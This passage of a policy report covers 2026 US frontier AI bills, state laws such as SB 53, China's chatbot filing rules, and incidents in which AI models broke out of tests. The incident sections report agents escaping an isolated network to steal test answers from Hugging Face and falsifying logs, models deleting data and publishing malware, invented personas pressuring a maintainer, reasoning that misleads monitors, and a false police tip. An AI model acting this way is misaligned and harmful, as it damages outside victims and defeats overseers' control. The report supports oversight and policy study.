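The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt state laws. Its chairman had suggested using a section of the Communications Act that protects telecommunications services, but it is hard to see how SB 53 prevents anyone from providing such a service. The Federal Trade Commission was to issue a policy statement about state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs, but SB 53 has no such requirement.

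White House advisers were to propose legislation setting a national standard that would preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres, state purchasing and other topics still to be decided. They sent Congress their framework in March 2026.

That framework was the order's clearest result for frontier AI. No federal suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act is publicly known. In November, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California was still implementing SB 53.

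States kept legislating despite the order. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act amendments 16 days after the Commerce Department's list was due, and in July Illinois went further than either state. Morrison Foerster had advised companies to keep complying with state laws because the order's legal basis was uncertain, and later events have not undermined that advice.

### The Great American AI Act

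Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and needed a Democratic partner. Trahan agreed to preemption in exchange for federal safety duties, and said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her to act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives the draft's length as 269 pages. The draft also covers schools, layoffs and cybersecurity.

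The disclosure duties closely follow SB 53. The main addition is outside verification. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The verifier would check whether the developer complied with the law and whether its precautions were adequate. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

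The sponsors would also make the testing centre permanent, move it out of NIST and give it $100 million a year, ten times its present budget. The centre would license the verifiers and could order extra audits. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a product that a verifier found too dangerous to release. The article defends private verifiers by arguing that the science of testing does not yet exist and somebody has to build it quickly.

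In return, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. They could still enforce laws of general application and laws on how people use or deploy AI. Trahan's office acknowledged that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized". California would also lose a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content.

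The boundary between development and deployment would sometimes be unclear. A state could probably still tell companies how to present chatbots to children. But if a child-safety law in effect required a company to retrain its model, a court would have to decide whether the state was regulating deployment or development.

Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, gave the most useful assessment of the draft in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). He called it the best federal framework yet proposed and still thought Congress should not pass it as written, because the preemption was too broad. He also found two weaknesses in the federal half of the bargain:

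- A developer had to hire a verifier and open its records, but it was unclear whether the developer had to fix what the verifier found.
- Employees would have protection only if they reported a violation of federal law. State law already protects most of them in that case. Someone who reported a serious danger that broke no law would have no protection under the draft.

### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later the sponsors moved the frontier provisions into a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925 with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

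The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the compute threshold of 10^26 operations and sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Developers in every tier would have to publish reports on new models and report critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit. A licensed verifier would continuously assess any "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

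These tests cover start-ups that are exempt from most of SB 53. A company with annual revenue of $400 million and $1 billion of AI spending would be a large developer under the bill, but SB 53 does not require it to have a safety framework or subject it to fines. A laboratory with no sales, however, would stay in the lowest tier no matter how much it spent, even if it kept a very dangerous model for its own use.

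The bill would close other gaps in SB 53. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could no longer comply by publishing a weak one. Bullock cites xAI, which satisfies California's law with a bare, general framework. Developers would have to report stolen weights or loss of control of a model even if nobody had been hurt. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the deadline for incident reports fell from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours.

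The verifier would judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The June draft also defined this term. The definition sets a limit on risk, which SB 53 does not, but the limit is permissive. A model with benefits worth $200 billion and a 2% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster would pass, because its expected loss is $100 billion (0.02 × $5 trillion). Few people would accept that risk. The bill does not prescribe this arithmetic, but a developer could argue for it from the text.

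Two other provisions weaken the bill. The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation, only Congress could bring those models back under the law. Licensed verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Immunity may be necessary to persuade firms to enter a business where one mistake could ruin them, but it also removes a strong reason to be careful, leaving the threat of losing their licence as the main incentive.

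### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 would give the Secretary of Commerce what no federal official has now, an explicit power to suspend a dangerous model. The power covers a model's development and its internal use as well as its release. The procedure would run as follows:

1. The Secretary decides provisionally that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
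2. The provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it, and lasts at most 45 days.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days and has the burden of justifying the order.
4. The Secretary can replace the provisional order with a final one, backed by written findings. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

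An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Violators would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

This procedure is much better than the one Anthropic faced in June, when it received a letter without reasons and had no hearing. But courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except to decide whether the law itself was unconstitutional. A Secretary could impose a mistaken provisional order for 18 days, as long as the controls on Anthropic lasted, and withdraw it before any court could consider whether the facts supported it.

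The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of mass harm. Read literally, this requires the chance of mass harm to exist now, even if the harm itself is not close. That reading would let the Secretary act early against dangers such as a pathogen that spreads before anyone notices it, but it would also give a hostile Secretary broad discretion.

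The same section would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause is evidently meant to prevent another improvised export control. It would not always succeed, because whether it applies depends on the government's reason for acting. Lutnick's June letter, for example, cited a rule on military intelligence. An official who gave a similar reason could claim that the clause did not apply, and the developer would have to prove otherwise in court.

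### What the FRONTIER Act would do to state law

The July text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the sponsors' targets. States could still pass laws on child safety, their own use of AI and the conduct of AI users.

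This list of subjects is much narrower than "development", the term used in the June draft, and critics of the draft noticed the change. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. California's whistleblower protections would apparently survive because they fall outside the three areas. A state might also be able to forbid the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as New York's original bill did, though developers would dispute that.

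The July text is harsher on the states than the June draft. It has no three-year limit, so the preemption would be permanent. The preemption would also take effect without delay, while large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. During that year, a company might have no legal duty to produce a safety framework. The word "new" also creates uncertainty, since California could argue that its existing duties are not new.

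Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for a committee vote in September and for adding language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, after OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). As of 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

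A November revision of the FRONTIER Act addressed the main complaint about preemption by making the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. It also added corrective orders and reporting of near misses.

### The rival proposals

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill of their own. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the terms. Developers would owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.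 Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

A duty of care goes further than SB 53, because a company could breach it while following its own published framework. But the duty is vague, so developers would not know what precautions were enough until courts had decided some cases or an agency had written rules.

The SAFE AI Act's House sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. On 19 November they published an outline, without bill text, and asked for comments. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for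 the states. Maloy's support shows that some Republicans also want to leave states room to go further.

The four broad proposals compare as follows:

| | Who is covered | Who tests | Who can stop a model | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Developers above 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue; main duties above $500 million | Licensed private verifiers, every six months | A court, at an attorney general's request | Laws specifically regulating model development displaced for three years |
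| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Developers above 10^26 operations, with duties rising by revenue and AI spending | Private auditors yearly; licensed verifiers continuously for the largest | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | Disclosure, audit and incident-reporting laws displaced permanently |
| Senate draft (September) | Developers of the most advanced models | In dispute | Federal government, subject to court challenge | Overridden |
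| SAFE AI Act (November outline) | Developers of frontier models | Outside reviewers check the companies' work | Federal government, in an emergency | States may go further |

Other bills focus on a single power. The AI Kill Switch Act, which members of both parties introduced in July after the Hugging Face break-in, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. A shutdown order could not stop people from running open weights they had already downloaded. The American AI Security Act of 18 September would add mandatory duties where Executive Order 14409 relies on consent, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The earlier *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025)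 would set up a federal testing programme to give Congress evidence for later rules.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most drastic of the bills. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued in November 2026 that the list of traits would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

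### One national rule or a federal floor

Trump argues that without a single rule, "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules". Developers do not train one model for California and another for Texas, so a strict state law in effect governs the whole country, including people who had no vote on it. A single rule would also save companies the cost of tracking up to 50 sets of definitions and deadlines, though for frontier safety that cost is small as long as the three states' laws remain so similar.

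Bullock makes a better case for federal rules, based on regulatory capacity. Auditors whom AI companies choose and pay will compete by being lenient unless a regulator sets standards for them, and Illinois lacks both explicit rulemaking power and the staff to do this for companies in California. The federal government has the intelligence agencies, the weapons laboratories and the money. If AI soon becomes a serious threat to national security, officials will need regulatory experience that takes years to build.

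Bullock's argument supports a federal law, but Congress can pass one without displacing state laws. Preemption is mainly a political concession to get the law passed. Bullock would accept limited preemption, in which Congress replaces state duties on disclosure, audits and incidents with stronger federal duties on the same subjects and preempts nothing else. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, similarly argued that a national standard should provide at least as much protection as the state laws it preempts.

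Supporters of a federal floor, which states could exceed, argue that a ceiling freezes the law while the technology changes. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the June draft's preemption a "generational mistake", because states have acted on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. The bills support his point, since their sponsors borrowed most of the disclosure rules from California, and Illinois required outside audits before any federal statute did.

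A ceiling also makes safety depend on one department. Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns, and the testing centre he oversees has lost two directors this year and stopped publishing. Under the July text, a Secretary who disliked the law could write weak minimum requirements, and no state could make up for them. The sponsors reduced this danger by letting state attorneys general receive reports and sue, but the attorneys general would be enforcing whatever rules the Secretary's department had written.

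The case for a federal floor is therefore stronger until a federal regulator has shown it can do the job. Congress could address the fair part of the industry's complaint by requiring states to accept equivalent federal reports. SB 53 already lets California do this for incident reports. If preemption is unavoidable, it should begin only when the federal duties do and expire unless Congress renews it.

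### What the November elections change

Democrats won control of both chambers in the midterm elections. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, lists 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few seats not yet counted. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, bills that the present Congress has not passed will have lapsed, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

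Broad preemption without federal safety duties, which failed even under Republican majorities, now has almost no chance of passing. Thune will lose control of the Senate's agenda, and Cruz will lose control of its Commerce Committee. The committee's senior Democrat, who would normally become its chair, published a framework on catastrophic AI risks in October, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports. On the same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

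Democrats can investigate without Trump's agreement. WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on the Commerce Department's export decisions, the testing centre's independence and staffing, and how companies test models before release. Congress could use these powers to demand the unpublished federal access framework, although the administration would probably resist.

To pass a bill, Democrats will need about five Republican senators to reach the 60 votes normally required to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoes the bill, an override takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. By WilmerHale's count, Democrats would need up to 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate to override a veto.

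A veto could therefore still block a federal floor, mandatory testing or a ban on superintelligence. Trump would also have reason to reject anything like the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause, because it would limit his own freedom to restrict models. But he wants a national standard that overrides state laws, and only Congress can enact one. The most likely bargain is limited preemption in exchange for binding federal duties.

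Without a bargain, the state laws remain in force, and a president cannot veto them. More of their requirements take effect in 2027 and 2028. Each new state requirement gives developers another reason to press Trump and the Republicans to accept federal rules in exchange for a single national standard.

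## What the AI incidents of 2026 showed about the rules

In 2026 the public learned that AI models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations during tests. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) begins its account in July with the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. As far as anyone has reported, no American authority discovered any of the break-ins, and no law required a developer to disclose one.

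### Break-ins during cyber tests

For the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking. It confined the models to an isolated network, but they found a way out and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It stopped the attack itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had traced the attack to its test. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

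That announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 23 July its staff began searching 141,006 test runs, and by the next day they had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. In each test the model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the tests.

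- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in the public repository that supplies most Python programs. Fifteen real systems ran it during the hour or so that it was available. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to reach that company's database.
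- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it found evidence that the company was real.

Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it could reach at first had noticed anything.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The July search had missed the records of this case, and staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

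The September report also corrected Anthropic's July explanation, which had blamed the break-ins mainly on the faulty set-up because the models' written reasoning described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic then replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had acted recklessly. In a simulated copy of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

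Much less is public about the other two developers, Meta and Google. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) appeared in August, and The Indian Express followed in September with *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Both companies confirmed the incidents. In July, KQED had warned that silence from Google, Meta and others did not prove that their models had behaved. Reuters also linked OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed.

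### The British test

Britain's testing institute, UK AISI, had a similar incident in its own laboratory. Its *Incident Report* describes a cyber challenge that staff ran 122 times with seven models. Staff had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. On 28 July, security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and staff ended every run within an hour.

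In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, notified GitHub, where this happened, and published its report a week after the discovery.

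The institute had opened the connection itself, so this was not an escape. But it is evidence that faulty containment alone does not explain the other cases. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test and found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other developers' models.

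### Government websites and a false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes less dramatic conduct on live websites. Claude models exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required payment or a token, and got around limits on their own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House.

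Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions forbade logging in, buying anything or entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

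The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works.

### Who found out, and when

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When the public learned |
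|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | June to July | Hugging Face | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Three Claude break-ins | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | 30 July |
| Fourth Claude break-in | January | Anthropic, August | 9 September |
| UK AISI's test | 25 to 28 July | UK AISI, 28 July | 4 August |
| False police tip | 18 July | Anthropic, within about two months | 9 October |

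Companies published quickly once they knew about an incident. Anthropic took six days after it found the first three cases, well within the 15 days California allows for a reportable incident. But the January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, and a reporting deadline that starts on discovery would not have shortened that delay.

Data breach laws did not fill the gap either. They generally require the organisation that holds personal data to tell the people affected when someone steals it. In the Claude cases, the victims had not noticed the theft, so they could not report it. Anthropic later knew about it but did not hold the data.

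Criminal law is also hard to apply to these incidents. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done what OpenAI's models did, Americans would call it cyber-espionage and expect an indictment or sanctions. But the main federal hacking statute punishes people who break in intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the attack.

### SB 53's four kinds of incident

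California was the only state with a frontier AI reporting duty in force, so a developer had to report an incident only if it was one of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53.

One category covers theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to injury. None of the incidents is known to have involved theft of weights, and Anthropic found that Claude had not copied itself out of any test. The incidents therefore lacked both the event and the injury that this category requires.

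Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The conduct closely matched the law. SB 53 lists cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and several models carried out such attacks, in runs that Anthropic measured at between 10 and 34 hours. But the damage was small, and nobody is known to have been hurt. Deleted or stolen data can count towards the law's $1 billion threshold, because the act's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines property to include intangible property. The loss of a few hundred database rows and the infection of 15 systems fall far below that threshold.

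SB 53 also covers loss of control of a model, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law does not define loss of control. The OpenAI escape would probably qualify in the ordinary sense of the term, but nobody was hurt. The police tip shows that whether the law covers an incident can depend on luck. If officers had believed the tip and injured an innocent man while arresting him, the developer might have had to report the incident to California, even though the model's conduct would have been the same.

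The remaining category, deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, requires no injury. The incidents divide as follows:

- **UK AISI's test** involved the clearest deception, but Mythos 5 aimed it at a software maintainer, and the law counts only deception of the developer.
- **The four Claude break-ins** involved no attempt to hide evidence, according to Anthropic. Its tests did show that Mythos 5's reasoning would have persuaded an automated monitor that nothing real was happening. That would be a failure of monitoring, but it is hard to prove that it was deception.
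- **The website cases** included a model avoiding limits that Anthropic had placed on its tools. The company reported nothing that suggests a greater risk of catastrophe.
- **The Hugging Face break-in** comes closest, because the agents falsified parts of their activity logs. The state's emergency office nevertheless concluded that it did not meet the threshold.

Another obstacle is that SB 53 requires reports only for models above its compute threshold and merely encourages them for models below it. Anthropic has not said whether Haiku 4.5 is above the threshold.

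Legislators knowingly created this gap by covering some kinds of incident only when they cause harm. The emergency office's spokesperson defended the result, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

A duty to report every case in which a model breaks into an outsider's systems would not produce enough trivial reports to bury the serious ones. Anthropic's search of 481 million records found four such cases. New York's law takes effect in January, but it copies California's definitions, so it will not help unless state officials use their power to add reporting duties. The November revision of the FRONTIER Act in Congress would require reports of near misses.

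Victims have one way to report incidents themselves, through the website described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. It accepts confidential reports from members of the public as well as developers. Hugging Face could have used it, but a victim can report an attack only after noticing it.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Because no AI law applied, the federal government turned to consumer protection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry begun that summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had also demanded testimony from people at other AI companies.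 Anthropic expects that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

The FTC's authority comes from section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the commission's policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The commission does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

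A published promise can create liability. Suppose a developer tells business customers that it tests dangerous abilities only in sealed environments, but never checks that the environments are sealed. If a test reaches the internet, the FTC could argue that the assurance misled customers who relied on it, even if every employee believed it. A developer that had promised nothing would face less legal risk.

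The FTC's power to act against deception covers more promises than SB 53 does. California makes a large developer follow its safety framework, but companies also make commitments elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes changes the company made after the break-ins, including conditions that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. If Anthropic ignored those conditions and left them out of its framework, the FTC would have a stronger basis for acting than California. SB 53 also supports the FTC's power by requiring large developers to publish a framework, so they can no longer avoid deception claims by saying nothing.

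However, deception law does little for victims of a break-in such as Hugging Face, which did not rely on a promise from OpenAI. To help them, the commission would have to use the ban on unfair practices, which requires a substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. Nobody could have avoided these attacks by choosing a different AI company, but the known injuries are small.

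The penalties also usually come late. For a first deception, the FTC normally obtains an order, and it can seek fines if the company violates that order. Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. Such an order could constrain an AI developer for many years, but it would not create a general duty to report incidents, and companies that have never been investigated would have no obligations under it.

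### Models that a company never releases

One of the Claude break-ins involved a model that Anthropic had not released. Unreleased models may soon matter more than public ones. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported on 24 November that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

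The instruments now in force cover such a model unevenly:

| Instrument | Effect on a model kept for internal use |
|---|---|
| SB 53 safety framework | Must describe how a large developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use |
| SB 53 risk summaries | A large developer sends them confidentially to the state, normally every three months |
| SB 53 incident reports | Required, but only for the four kinds of incident |
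| SB 53 transparency report | Not required |
| Federal access framework | No review, because the review period is tied to release to trusted partners |
| Testing centre's agreements | Testing only if the developer agrees |
| Export controls | Could restrict access by foreign employees, as the June letter to Anthropic did |
| FTC | Can act on misleading statements or on injury to consumers |

SB 53 goes furthest, but officials may still learn about a model late. A company that starts using a new model in early January might not send its next summary until the end of March, and in the meantime the model could write code and run experiments across the company's systems. A company can also have an outside evaluator test an unreleased model without publishing a transparency report, because SB 53 does not count that as deployment. The public knows that Anthropic's research model was roughly as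 capable as Mythos 5 mainly because the research model carried out an attack.

Under rules that begin at release, a company that decides a model is too dangerous to sell avoids the public report and federal review that a safer model would face. Holding the model back gives people substantial protection from criminals who would misuse it, but it does not protect them from the model's own actions. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. UK AISI similarly warned after its test that harm can come from capable agents that exceed their authority inside a research setting, as well as from people who misuse public models.

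OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Any rule that applies at release has this drawback, which strengthens the argument for basing some duties on a model's abilities or internal use instead. Congress would have to write most of those duties, because the federal access framework is voluntary and California's summaries cannot stop a company from using a model.

### What voluntary disclosure achieved

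The companies' own reports still revealed a great deal, probably much more than California would have learned from a statutory form with four boxes. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to find three break-ins within three days, and Anthropic then urged other laboratories to search too. Anthropic also published the record of the Mythos 5 attack for other researchers to study, gave METR access to employees and confidential information, and admitted that its testing before release had not led it to expect behaviour this serious.

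Disclosure worked less well where a company had more to lose. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited outside investigators to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular behaviour in May. The public learned of the German website from journalists. Anthropic corrected its mistaken first explanation after about six weeks. A company less willing to correct itself could have left the mistake in place, because no official had the records to contradict it.

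The incentives may also get worse. The FTC's first confirmed subpoenas went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had published more about their failures than their rivals. The commission has good reason to investigate them, but a general counsel at another company could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to look for break-ins. *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and others, urges California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and expects such incidents to become more frequent.

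Aviation offers a model for separating reporting from punishment. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of unsafe events from pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar program for AI could protect developers that promptly report a break-in, but leave them subject to full penalties if they hide one or ignore its cause. To address the delays of 2026, it would also need to require developers to search their test records regularly, since they cannot report incidents they have not looked for.

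## How China governs frontier AI

China's binding rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video) took effect in August 2023, two months before Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Companies must put most public chatbots through a security assessment and register them with the internet regulator before launch. The rules mainly control the content a service may produce. Since 2024 Chinese institutions have also written a good deal about the risks of AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks and of losing control of AI, but little of that binds developers.

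The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official document on AI *anquan* may list subversive speech, stolen data, rogue AI and a shortage of imported chips together.

### The 2023 measures

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is also an office of the Communist Party. In July 2023 the CAC and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. In Digital Policy Alert's translation, the aims in Article 1 include promoting the "healthy development" of the technology and protecting national security, "social public interests" and the rights of citizens and organisations.

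The measures have legal force. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that incites subversion, separatism or terrorism. When they find illegal content, they must stop generating it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. Inspectors can require them to explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang conclude that the measures focus particularly on the safety and security of information content.

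The measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. They expressly exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there, so they do not cover a model that a laboratory keeps for its own staff, however capable it is.

### How a company files a service

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators read this broadly enough to catch nearly every public chatbot. The procedure runs as follows:

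1. The company assesses its own training data, model and safeguards, normally against the national standard described below.
2. It sends the provincial cyberspace office its assessment report, user agreement, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions.
3. The provincial office checks the documents, tests the service itself and passes the file to the CAC in Beijing.
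4. The CAC reviews the file. If it accepts it, it adds the service to a public list and the company can launch.

An app that only calls a model already listed by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) needs just a simpler registration with the CAC's provincial office. The CAC had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025.

This procedure gives the Chinese state a routine chance to refuse a chatbot before the public can use it, which no American authority has. What the state learns from the procedure depends on the tests.

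### One filing in numbers

The tests come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard, translated as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets requirements for training data, models and safeguards. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, so no law obliges a company to follow it. But according to its introduction, the standard supports filing, and a company that ignored it would be very unlikely to get through that process. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry helped to draft it. An earlier version, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, already used keyword lists and banks of test questions.

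A company that wants to launch a text chatbot in Chinese and English starts by sampling each website it plans to collect training data from. If more than 5% of a site's sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company must not collect from that site. It then filters the data it has collected. To check the filtering, assessors read at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96% must be clean. Software then checks at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

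The company also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. The questions must cover 31 types of risk in five groups. The standard sets a minimum number of questions for each type, and the company decides how to divide the rest among them.

| Group of risks | Types | Minimum questions per type | Minimum for the group | Share of the minimums |
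|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 | 35% |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 | 40% |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing copyright | 5 | 20 | 100 | 9% |
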